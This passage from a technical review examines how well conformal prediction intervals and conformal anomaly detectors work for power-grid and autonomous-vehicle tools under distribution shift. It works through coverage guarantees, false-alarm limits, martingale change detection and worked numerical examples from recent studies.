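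Successive states of a running system are seldom exchangeable, unlike random draws from an unchanging population. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, give three reasons: states close in time depend on each other, the distribution of states changes, and errors accumulate when a model takes its own predictions as input. They calibrate instead on independent samples from the system's long-run distribution of states. This suits a system that has settled into a regular pattern of operation, but a grid that has just entered a new configuration has no long-run record of operating in it.

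### An average over all cases

Suppose that 5 percent of a grid's states are of an unusual kind on which the tool is always badly wrong. They supply the largest 5 percent of the calibration errors, so a 90 percent interval has to contain 94.7 percent of the ordinary outcomes to make up for them:

0.95 × 94.7% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 90%

The guarantee holds, yet in unusual states the operator always gets a wrong interval that looks like any other. If such states rose to 30 percent of the total, overall coverage would fall to 66 percent without any change in the tool.

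Statisticians call the overall coverage rate *marginal coverage* and the rate for a particular input *conditional coverage*. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) warns that good marginal coverage "can mask severe local failures".

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group of similar cases, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction, but each group then needs enough cases of its own. If a Slovenian state counts as one case, a 90 percent interval for a new state requires at least nine earlier states with the same line configuration. Only 53 of the 1,785 configurations that Cerar and colleagues counted have ten or more states, and about half of those 53 lasted no more than 14 hours.

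With continuous measurements, every state is in effect a group of one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs that any method guaranteeing coverage at every such state, without assumptions about the distribution, would produce intervals of infinite expected length and so would not be useful.

The reason is that a small region of inputs might come up only once in 10,000 cases. A calibration set of 99 cases would then have about a 99% chance of containing none from that region. Without any, the data look the same whether outcomes there are ordinary or extreme, so a method that has to be right either way must allow for every outcome. Since any input could lie in such a region, the method must allow for every outcome at every input. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for ranges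 meant to contain the mean or median outcome at a given input, which is closer to what a weighted average of stored cases estimates.

Recent remedies offer weaker guarantees or require stronger assumptions. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) gives bounds on the share of inputs that can have poor coverage. By Markov's inequality, if intervals fail 10 percent of the time on average, they can fail half the time or more for at most 20 percent of inputs, and every time for at most 10 percent. Another bound, from Cantelli's inequality, is tighter when coverage varies little between inputs. If the standard deviation of coverage is 5 percentage points, the 20 percent limit falls to about 1.5 percent. However, engineers would have to estimate that variation, and neither bound identifies which inputs have poor coverage.

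*Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) obtains a guarantee at a single chosen input if the distribution of outcomes is regular enough near that input. This condition resembles the founding assumption of case-based reasoning, and it is hard to check where there are no nearby cases. Tran and colleagues offer a version whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the amount of data grows without limit, but this does not guarantee coverage for a state that the archive has never contained.

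In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict the probability that the interval for a given case will contain the outcome. This can reveal groups of cases with poor coverage before a tool goes into service. But the second model also learns from known outcomes, so its prediction for a very unfamiliar state is another extrapolation.

### The width of the interval far from the data

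The basic method uses the same q for every case. At the invented power station, the retrieval tool estimates 0.29 seconds for 900 MW, and q is still 0.02, so the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds, as narrow as the one at 600 MW. The true clearing time is 0.19 seconds, slightly shorter than the 0.20-second fault, so an operator relying on any value in the interval would wrongly conclude that the station is safe.

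Engineers can make the width vary by dividing each calibration error by a scale meant to be larger for harder cases, then multiplying q by the new case's scale. An obvious choice is a scale based on a support measure such as nearest distance. Suppose the scale is 1 + d, where d is the distance to the nearest stored case and 100 MW counts as a distance of one. If calibration gives q = 0.018, the interval at 900 MW, where d = 2, extends 0.054 seconds each way, from about 0.24 to 0.34 seconds. This is almost three times as wide as the fixed-width interval, but it still does not contain the true value.

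The scale widens the interval as the distance from stored cases grows, but calibration can't show whether it widens it fast enough. The calibration cases in this example lie between 500 and 700 MW, so none is more than half a unit from a stored case. A scale that doubled the width at a distance of two and one that tripled it would fit those cases about equally well if the two behaved the same at short distances. The average guarantee also holds for any scale that the engineers fix before calibration, so it can't be used to check whether the scale is right at 900 MW.

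### Repairs for changed conditions

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) groups methods for handling changed conditions into three families: weighting the calibration cases, updating the interval as outcomes arrive, and allowing for the worst shift within set bounds.

**Weighting** gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. For an input x, let r(x) be its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Each calibration case receives the share

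pᵢ = r(xᵢ) / ( Σⱼ r(xⱼ) + r(x_new) )

The method gives the new case a share by the same formula and treats its unknown error as infinite. It then adds up the calibration errors' shares, from smallest error to largest, and stops at the error where the total reaches 1 − α. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and 99 calibration cases give the ordinary answer, the 90th smallest error.

Suppose the new state is 20 times as probable under the new conditions as under the old, while the calibration ratios still add up to 99. The new state's share is 20/119, or 17 percent. The calibration shares then add up to only 83 percent, short of the required 90, so the interval is infinite. With these numbers, the interval is infinite whenever the new state's ratio is above 11. If the old conditions could never have produced the state, its ratio has no finite value. Of the repairs described here, therefore,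 only weighting can lead a tool to abstain because it has too few past data near the new case.

This assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so that a given input still leads to the same outcomes. The failed relay channel at the invented station violates this assumption, because the fault now lasts longer while every input looks the same. It also assumes that someone knows the ratios. Estimating them requires a sample of inputs from the new conditions, but an operator who has just entered a new state has only one input from it.

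*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) deals with uncertain ratios by giving each weight a lower and an upper limit and taking the widest band these limits allow. In its formulas the new case's own weight always takes its upper limit, so doubt about how unusual the case is widens the band. In the paper's experiments, the bands widened under stronger shifts and narrowed with more data. The limits must contain the true weights, though, and engineers have to estimate those limits from the same scarce sample.

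**Adaptive updating** needs no ratios. After each outcome, the tool changes q by the rule

q_next = q + γ·(e − α)

where e is 1 if the interval failed to contain the outcome and 0 if it succeeded, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 seconds, a failure adds 0.009 seconds to each side of the next interval and a success removes 0.001. The gains and losses balance only if one interval in ten fails.

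Adding up these changes over M forecasts gives

failure rate − α = (q_end − q_start) / (γM)

The formula doesn't depend on exchangeability. If no error can exceed B, then q cannot move by more than B + γ, and the failure rate over M outcomes must be within (B/γ + 1)/M of the target. The New England clearing times lie between 0.06 and 2.00 seconds, so B is 1.94. With γ = 0.01, bringing the failure rate within 5 percentage points of the target could take 3,900 outcomes, or more than five months of hourly states.

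Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, proves that the guarantee covers only the failure rate over a finished period. Intervals that are too wide for part of a year and too narrow for the rest can meet the yearly target without having the right width for any single case. Meeting the target may be enough for an auditor, but it doesn't show an operator whether the next interval is reliable enough to act on.

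Li's largest real example is the Australian electricity market's move to five-minute settlement on 1 October 2021. A 90 percent interval based on earlier forecast errors and then held fixed covered only 51.5 percent of the next 400 days. Li also tested methods that update from outcomes, including two that restart on the announced date. By the 50th day, every method had arrived at a width that would cover less than 45 percent of the remaining days, perhaps because conditions kept changing.

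Restarting works better when the new conditions are stable. One of Li's methods calibrates only on errors from after the announced date. In simulations of a large, sudden shift, its coverage at the 50th forecast differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the best of five methods that did not use the date.

Grid operators know the dates of planned maintenance, so they could restart in the same way. But in the Slovenian archive, the line configurations with more than one state lasted a median of three hours from the first state to the last. Hourly simulations would typically supply about three errors before the next change, while a guaranteed 90 percent interval needs nine. Updating would also require the hourly simulations to continue.

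**Worst-case allowances** widen the interval in advance. Aolaritei and colleagues describe a shift with two numbers, the small amount by which every case may move and the share ρ of cases that may move anywhere. Suppose the small movements can increase any error by up to 0.01 seconds and ρ is 0.05. An engineer with 99 calibration cases would take the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, then add 0.01 seconds. The 95th smallest error gives 95 percent coverage under the old conditions, and the added 0.01 seconds allows for the small movements. Even if the 5 percent of cases that may move anywhere all fall outside the interval, coverage is still 90 percent.

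Someone has to choose both numbers before seeing the new conditions. Earlier allowances, based on a family of measures called f-divergences, exclude any condition that had zero probability in the past, such as a switching configuration that could never have occurred in the calibration data. The newer method permits such conditions, but only for the share ρ. With α = 0.1, the interval becomes infinite once ρ reaches 0.1, and on a day when a line is out for maintenance, ρ would have to be 1 because every state has the new configuration.

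### Eight models during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test of how far coverage can fall. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July, and tested them on later records. Each task was to choose from a list of categories, so the conformal method returned a set of possible answers instead of a numerical range. The target coverage was 90 percent. The table shows averages over the 50 models trained for each task. Its last column is the share of a model's total feature importance from its most influential input.

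| What the model predicts | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July | Coverage afterwards | Drop (points) | Top input's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% |
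| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% |

The sales-group models' coverage was below target even before the main shift. Lee attributes this to the large number of possible answers, but the timing of the data is a more likely cause. Lee calibrated on the first half of the February-to-July period and checked coverage on the second half, when the pandemic had already changed the data. The conformal guarantee doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, and with more than 35,000 calibration cases, chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

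Three standard indicators of shift flagged all eight tasks: a measure of the difference between two samples, a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones, and a stability index from credit scoring. (For the stability index, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, far below the conventional threshold of 0.1.) The inputs had changed, but none of the indicators had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the drop in coverage. The classifier separated old cases from new almost perfectly in every task, including the sales-office task, where coverage hardly changed. A user who withdrew every flagged model would have lost one that still worked, but ignoring the flags would have meant keeping three that failed more than three quarters of the time.

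The drop in coverage depended more on which inputs had changed and how heavily the model relied on them. For shipping conditions and sales group, the most influential input was a sales document number, and the numbers in the test period barely overlapped with those in training. The sales-office models also used the sales organisation, which mostly stayed the same. The top input's share had a rank correlation with the drop in coverage of 0.83 across the eight tasks and 0.85 across 16 tasks from nine fields. Engineers can calculate this share before deployment, but it predicted the drop much less well for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43).

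The size of the answer sets was not a useful warning sign. In the worst tasks, the sets shrank while coverage fell sharply, so the models appeared more certain as they became less reliable. Adaptive updating recovered between 47 and 72 percentage points of coverage in the three worst tasks, mostly by making the sets much larger. In the sales group task, a typical set grew to at least 74 percent of the 459 categories, or about 340. Retraining every quarter gained 19 points for shipping conditions but only 2 for sales group.

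### Conformal predictions on power grids

Conformal methods for grids have had few tests of this kind. In *Conformalized Prediction of Post-Fault Voltage Trajectories*, Mollaali, Zufferey and colleagues (2024) predicted how the voltage at one bus of the New England grid would change after a fault. Their neural network uses the voltage from the first half second or so after the fault clears to estimate lower and upper limits for the rest of the curve. These limits contained about 81 percent of the true values, against a target of 95 percent. After the team calibrated the limits on 100 further simulated faults, coverage came close to the target in most settings.

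The 100 test faults came from the same simulations as the calibration faults, with loads within 30 percent of normal and one faulted line disconnected after 100 to 333 milliseconds. The team reports no test outside those conditions. Calibration widened every range by the same amount, whether the grid was recovering or losing stability. Coverage here is an average over points along the curves, so 95 percent coverage could mean that every curve briefly leaves its range or that one curve in twenty lies entirely outside it.

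Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026), in *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies*, use the method before any fault to decide how much spare capacity each line needs in case demand or renewable output differs from the forecast. They state that their guarantee applies only when past and future forecast errors come from the same forecasting system and the generators split imbalance corrections in the same fixed proportions. Changing which generators are running can break this condition, and such changes were frequent in Slovenia.

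Their design has one advantage for new switching configurations because it calibrates on forecast errors and uses the grid equations to calculate how those errors affect each line. If a line went out of service, an engineer could in principle apply the equations for the altered grid to the same past errors and obtain new margins without waiting for new data.

The most informative test is in *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (Taghieh and Park, 2026). The paper's controller adjusts power on a simulated nine-bus grid to keep the frequency of three generators within 0.5 hertz of normal after a disturbance. About 50 times a second in simulated time, it predicts the frequencies a few steps ahead and adds a conformal margin for error. If the prediction plus the margin stays within the band, the controller certifies the next step as safe.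 Otherwise, it abstains from certifying the step but keeps operating.

A neural network uses the latest measurements to estimate the likely size of the error, and calibration multiplies that estimate by a single number. Taghieh and Park treated each simulated disturbance as one case and recorded its largest ratio of actual to estimated error. This avoids counting hundreds of overlapping moments as independent evidence, and the guarantee then covers a whole disturbance rather than each moment separately. With 41 calibration cases and a 95 percent target, the multiplier is the 40th smallest of these ratios.

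On 42 test disturbances from the same set of conditions, the margins held throughout in 38, or 90.5 percent. That is below the target, but the shortfall could be due to chance, since a correctly calibrated method would fail in four or more with a probability of 0.19. The guarantee was approximate because the team calibrated with the margins switched off, and switching them on changes how the controller behaves. The controller issued a certificate at 47 percent of moments, and none was wrong in these tests. A constant margin covered all 42 disturbances but never allowed a certificate, because at 1.42 hertz it was wider than the band.

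Taghieh and Park then tested a case the guarantee does not cover. They simulated a fault that permanently disconnected one line, an outage they had excluded from all the training, calibration and test data. The margin widened to about 2.4 hertz during the disturbance, which stopped the controller from issuing certificates, and narrowed again as the grid settled. The controller certified 87 percent of moments, and none of those certificates was wrong.

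They repeated the test with five other lines. The data contained outages of these lines, but never a fault followed by a permanent outage. After one of the lines was disconnected, the controller issued four wrong certificates in a row. Its margin was at most 0.11 hertz, while the actual error reached 0.25 hertz and one generator went as far as 0.64 hertz from normal. These were the controller's only wrong certificates. It issued none after losing the line whose outage was missing from the data, so an engineer relying on a list of recorded outages would have suspected the wrong line.

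## How reliably do conformal tests detect an unfamiliar case?

A conformal interval puts a range around a tool's answer, but engineers can use the same kind of ranking to test whether the state itself is unfamiliar. They score how strange each past state looks, then see where the new state's score ranks among them. This method, *conformal anomaly detection*, doesn't require knowledge of what a fault would do, so it gives a result as soon as the state arrives. It holds false alarms to a rate the engineers choose, but it doesn't limit how often unfamiliar states are missed.

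### From a strangeness score to a p-value

Engineers start with a *strangeness score*, which is any function that gives higher values to less typical states. The distance to the nearest stored state is one example. They calculate the score for n calibration states that they did not use to build it. For a new state, the *conformal p-value* is

p = (1 + number of calibration states at least as strange as the new one) / (n + 1)

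If four of 99 calibration states are at least as strange as the new one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. The tool raises an alarm when p is at or below a chosen level α.

The limit on false alarms comes from the same rank argument as the interval guarantee, which Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, prove step by step for control engineers. With 99 calibration states, the p-value is 0.05 or lower only if the new state is among the five strangest of the 100. In general, for a state exchangeable with the calibration states,

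P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

The proof covers only states like the calibration states, so it doesn't show how often the test misses unfamiliar ones. At the invented power station, suppose the score is the difference between the power sent and the nearest studied level (500, 600 or 700 MW). The 900 MW case is 200 MW from the nearest level, further than any calibration state, so its p-value is 0.01. The case with 600 MW and one line out of service has a score of zero. All 99 calibration states score at least that high, so its p-value is 1, the highest possible.

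A random number would be an even worse score. A test at the 1 percent level would then flag 1 percent of familiar states, as the guarantee allows, but miss 99 percent of unfamiliar ones. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that the guarantee holds regardless of the score's quality, but that this quality determines how many anomalies the test finds.

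In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) list three possible causes of an alarm: the case may be unfamiliar, it may be a rare example from the same source as the training data, or the training data may not have been independent draws from one distribution. The p-value alone can't distinguish between them.

### The price of a 1 percent false-alarm rate

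A test at the 1 percent level produces about 88 false alarms a year if it runs on hourly states (8,760 tests), and about 175 if it runs every 30 minutes.

Whether operators will tolerate this depends on what share of the alarms are correct. Suppose one hourly state in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the test catches 90 percent of them. The test would raise about eight correct alarms and 88 false ones a year, so roughly 92 percent of its alarms would be false.

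Some methods directly control the percentage of alarms that are false, called the *false discovery rate*. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts a batch of m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that this works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran a demonstration on a standard benchmark, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 20 percent. The test found 99 percent of the anomalies, and 18 percent of its alarms were false.

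The procedure suits an engineer reviewing yesterday's states better than an operator deciding about the current one. Some versions decide case by case, but they raise fewer alarms. The batch version also needs very small p-values to raise an alarm. In a day of 24 hourly states with a target of 10 percent, a lone unfamiliar state must have a p-value of at most 0.1/24, or about 0.0042, to be flagged.

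With n calibration states, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), however unfamiliar the state being tested. A test at the 1 percent level therefore needs at least 99 calibration states, and the daily batch needs 239. With fewer, the test cannot raise an alarm for a lone unfamiliar state.

Even 99 states leave the true false-alarm rate uncertain. The test then flags any state that is stranger than all 99, so the rate depends on how strange the strangest of them happens to be. Bates and colleagues give its distribution when scores have no ties, a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 99 calibration states and a 1 percent level, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2 percent is

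0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 0.135

About one such detector in seven would therefore produce more than 175 false alarms a year instead of 88, and would keep doing so until someone recalibrated it. With 999 calibration states, only about one in 200 would produce that many.

Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that the limit holds for at least 90 percent of the calibration sets an engineer might draw. With n calibration states, the smallest p-value their simplest adjustment can give is 1 − 0.1^(2/n), so a 1 percent test needs about 460 states.

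### One pool or many configurations?

These requirements create a problem for a grid that changes its switching configuration often. The most common configuration in the Slovenian archive has 38 states. If an engineer tests one of them against the other 37, its p-value can't be lower than 1/38, or 0.026, so a test at the 1 percent level would never raise an alarm. Raising the level to 2.7 percent would make alarms possible, but would also produce about 230 false alarms a year if states are tested hourly.

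For most configurations, the lowest possible p-value is much higher. It is 0.5 if the configuration has occurred only once before, and exactly 1 if it has never occurred, because n is then zero. A test within each configuration would therefore pass every state whose configuration is new, so the tool would need a separate rule to refer those states.

Pooling all the configurations solves the shortage. If engineers used half of the 4,393 Slovenian states to build the score and the other half for calibration, p-values could be as low as about 0.0005. But the false-alarm limit would be an average over configurations. If rare configurations made up 5 percent of the states, the test could flag 20 percent of those states and no others, and still meet its 1 percent target.

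Pooling can also hide unfamiliar states. Suppose the invented station sometimes has a third line in service and then routinely sends 900 MW. If the pool includes those states, a test that scores power alone would accept 900 MW over two lines, the case that throws the station out of step.

An engineer could compromise by comparing each state with others in its own configuration, dividing the result by the usual spread there, and pooling these standardised scores. This assumes that a standardised score means the same in every configuration. The engineer can partly check that assumption by counting false alarms separately for each of the larger configurations, but the smallest ones have too few states.

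Whether to pool configurations should depend on which equipment changes. Pooling seems reasonable in Slovenia, where all the configurations differed only in foreign lines and matching those lines made little difference to clearing times at similar electrical distances. It would be much riskier on a grid whose own lines go in and out of service.

### A calibration set with the wrong mix of states

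The calibration states should all be familiar, but a real archive may contain a few that aren't, such as snapshots with faulty measurements. These usually have high strangeness scores, so they make new states look more ordinary by comparison. With 99 calibration states and a 1 percent level, a new state raises an alarm only if it scores higher than all of them, so a single faulty snapshot with an extreme score can prevent alarms for unfamiliar states that score below it.

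Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect on six image datasets. The familiar images came from the same collection in all six, and the outliers came from a different collection each time. The table shows averages for a test at the 1 percent level, with detections given relative to a test that leaves the outliers in the reference data.

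| Treatment of the calibration data | False alarms, 1% outliers | False alarms, 5% outliers | Detections, 1% outliers | Detections, 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the outliers in | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove every outlier (an ideal) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest scores and remove the outliers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
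| Check 50 random cases and keep only the familiar ones | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With 5 percent outliers, the contaminated test detected only about half as many outliers as the ideal test. Removing the highest scores without checking them led to the most detections, but it also deleted familiar cases and raised false alarms to more than three times the target. The test using the small clean sample detected none, because 50 cases can't produce a p-value below 0.0196. The best practical method was to have a person check the 50 strangest calibration cases.

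Contamination can also increase false alarms if the contaminating outliers look more ordinary than the familiar cases. Bashari and colleagues consider this less common because it requires either a poor score or outliers designed to escape detection.

An archive can distort p-values even if every state in it is familiar. When case-based reasoning researchers delete redundant cases to save search time, they remove mostly typical ones. Unusual cases then make up a larger share of the archive, so new states receive higher p-values and the test misses more. In the New England archive, every line is in service, so if the score took line status into account, the test would flag almost every day with maintenance on a working grid. Engineers should therefore calibrate on states drawn in the proportions that live operation produces, even if the tool's answers come from a different archive.

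### Accumulating evidence over time

One p-value of 0.08 is unremarkable, but 20 in a row would suggest that something has changed. Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values, but it assumes they are independent, and these all share one calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few strange cases, every p-value is too low. Bates and colleagues found that with three new cases for every calibration case, a Fisher test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent had a true rate of 20.5 percent.

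*Conformal martingales* avoid this by ranking each new state among all the states so far, including those that arrived after monitoring began. With ties broken at random, the p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1 for as long as the states are exchangeable. The test places imaginary bets against that pattern. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each state by a betting function, such as

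f(p) = 1 / (2√p)

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The average multiplier over all p-values is 1, so if nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the capital has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed this threshold as a signal for retraining a model, and ran three martingales in parallel and required two of them to agree.

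Such a test detects a changed population. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the capital by 125, which is enough to raise an alarm when the capital is at its starting value. A single strange state would need a p-value of 0.000025 to multiply the capital by 100. Getting one that low requires comparing the state with 40,000 others, or more than four and a half years of hourly states.

The test also takes longer to detect a change the longer it has run on familiar states. The bets are fair on average because a few large wins balance many small losses, but in a typical run the capital shrinks by about 18 percent per state. After 1,000 familiar states, it is around 10⁻⁸⁴. If every later state then had a p-value of 0.05, the capital would take 246 states to reach 100, compared with six from a fresh start. After 10,000 familiar states, it would take about 2,400.

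In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of the standard method can indeed grow in proportion to the time before the change. They correct this by starting a new series of bets at every time step, each with a small share of the initial capital. The shares add up to no more than 1, which preserves the limit on false alarms. A series that starts just before the change has no old losses to recover. If the change comes after T cases, the delay is then approximately

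delay ≈ ln T / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new distribution is from the old one. For a bell curve that shifts by 1.2 standard deviations, D is 0.72, so the formula gives about 10 cases after 1,000 familiar ones and 13 after 10,000. It describes the limit for very late changes, and real delays can be longer. In a simulation of this shift, the new method's median delay was about 350 times shorter than the standard method's for the latest change tested.

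Some operators might accept occasional false alarms in return for a test that never has to stop. They can set the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. *Retrain or not retrain* used a target of a million cases, which would be 114 years of hourly states. With an average of one false alarm a year, the method of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas would take roughly 13 hours to detect the same shift. Testing each state separately would give 88 false alarms a year, but most of the recurring Slovenian configurations, which lasted a median of three hours, would have ended before the slower method raised an alarm.

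These delays also depend on the assumption that successive cases are independent. Load varies with the time of day, so a grid's evening states differ from its morning ones even if nothing is wrong. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that a martingale on time-correlated inputs will keep growing even when the inputs are familiar. *WATCH* (2025) extends the method with weighted p-values, which can test for departures from an expected pattern of change rather than from exchangeability. Engineers might use this to account for the daily load cycle, if they could estimate the weights.

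*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) reported that, when the data were independent and the change came early enough, conformal martingales detected it with average delays comparable to those of methods that had approximate knowledge of the data before and after the change.

### Rain, painted lines and missing sensors

Cai and Koutsoukos tested conformal detection on a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. One neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and another controls the brakes. They trained the distance network with rain levels between 0 and 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, then ran 200 episodes in which the rain usually grew heavier as the car approached. The rain stayed below 20 in 108 episodes and exceeded it in the other 92. The rain changed only the images, but in one episode it caused a distance error of almost 11 metres and the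 car crashed.

The study compared two detectors. The first uses a neural network to reconstruct each image several times and treats images it reconstructs poorly as strange. The second compresses each image into a short list of numbers and measures how far these are from the centre of the training images. Both convert their scores into p-values and combine them in a martingale. The first detector evaluates each image separately and then accumulates the results, while the second evaluates the last 5 to 20 images together. In practice, both respond to a run of strange images rather than a single one.

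| Detector | Settings tested | False alarms in 108 episodes | Misses in 92 episodes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 6 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.88 to 0.99 s |
| Distance from centre | 6 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.60 to 1.04 s |

The car starts about 100 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, or 25 to 28 metres a second. The delay is therefore short enough for detection to be useful, but it is not negligible.

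The low false-alarm count is a measured result and does not follow from the conformal guarantee. The team searched for alarm thresholds that kept the average delay below 25 frames, and does not describe using separate episodes for that search. Its p-value formula also omits the 1 normally added to both the numerator and the denominator, so a p-value can be zero, which is incompatible with the guarantee.

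In a second experiment, the team painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in 69. The other 36 alarms correctly flagged an unfamiliar road, though the car would have been safe without them. The team doesn't report how often the detectors raised alarms on unpainted roads in this experiment, so we can infer little about how selective they were.

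Later researchers built other detectors that use conformal methods or human feedback to limit false alarms. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to detect. They trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the pole stayed up even though the movements were very different from those in training.

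Their alternative predicts a vehicle's path five time steps ahead and subtracts a safety allowance from the predicted clearance. The allowance adjusts as outcomes arrive, using the adaptive updating described for intervals. In one test, a small simulated racing car lost five of its 21 laser distance readings. With the adaptive allowance alone, the monitor predicted 56 percent of the safety violations, no more than with a fixed conformal allowance. The team then retrained the path predictor using driving data it had predicted badly under the new condition. After retraining, the monitor predicted 94 percent of violations, an average of 4.75 steps in advance, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 92 to 76 percent.

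The monitor evaluates individual situations, but it detects approaching collisions, so its 6 percent miss rate can't be compared with the figures for rain. The improvement also required data from the unfamiliar condition, which no operator has when first encountering it. Lin and colleagues further assume that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles.

### A population test on the New England grid

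*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a non-conformal method that shows what a test of a changed population can achieve on a power grid. The method tests whether more than 5 percent of a batch of about 1,000 cases would become unstable, without simulating how each case develops. The study used 12,852 simulated faults on the New England 39-bus grid.

The input for each case is 50 generator measurements taken just after the fault clears, which a neural network compresses into eight numbers. The team trained the network on 5,000 cases, 5 percent of them unstable. It learned to predict how the generators would move while keeping the eight numbers close to a simple distribution. The test compares these numbers for a new batch with those for a reference set, and raises an alarm if the difference is larger than in 90 percent of acceptable batches.

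The table shows results over 200 repetitions. The false-alarm column covers batches with no unstable cases, where the target rate is 10 percent. The miss column covers batches in which 20 percent of cases were unstable.

| Method | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, eight numbers | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| One number and a different training penalty | 14.5% | 43.5% |
| Network trained only to predict movements | 11.0% | 0% |
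| Network trained only for a simple distribution | 11.5% | 71.0% |
| Direct comparison of the raw measurements | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Comparison of a classifier's predictions | 100% | 0% |

The network that learned only to predict movements did as well as the full method, so the full method's extra design brought no benefit on this grid. The classifier probably raised false alarms because its test responds to any difference from the reference set. In that set 5 percent of cases were unstable, so the test also raised an alarm when a batch had a smaller share of unstable cases.

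These results depend on the strong assumption that new stable and unstable cases resemble earlier cases of the same type, and only their proportions change. The team ensured this by mixing cases from one dataset, and no batch contained a new kind of state. The same 950 stable cases also appeared in the reference set and every test batch, which removes much of the random variation that real batches would have.

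When the assumption fails, the alarm can be misleading. In a simpler experiment with a weight on a spring, Zheng and colleagues changed the forces so that unstable cases no longer looked like earlier ones. The test reacted to this change in appearance and raised alarms before the share of unstable cases had passed the limit.

The batch size is another obstacle for an operator. At one case an hour, collecting 1,000 cases takes about six weeks, and a single dangerous state among them would barely change the result. The measurements also come from the moment after a fault, and no grid has 1,000 short circuits in six weeks, so engineers would have to simulate each fault until it clears. Zheng and colleagues accept that engineers who can run full simulations should use them to count the unstable cases instead.

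### Setting an upper limit on misses

Since no conformal guarantee covers misses, engineers have to measure them on cases that they know to be unfamiliar. A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of m that makes this probability 5 percent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

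For the 92 rainy episodes, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3.2 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 cases without a miss. If there is one miss in n cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need roughly 470 cases to show the same thing.

The cases must be independent. The many images in each braking episode share the same car, approach and rainfall, so the 92 episodes count as 92 cases, not thousands. Similarly, 1,000 grid states recorded during one line outage are evidence mainly about that outage.

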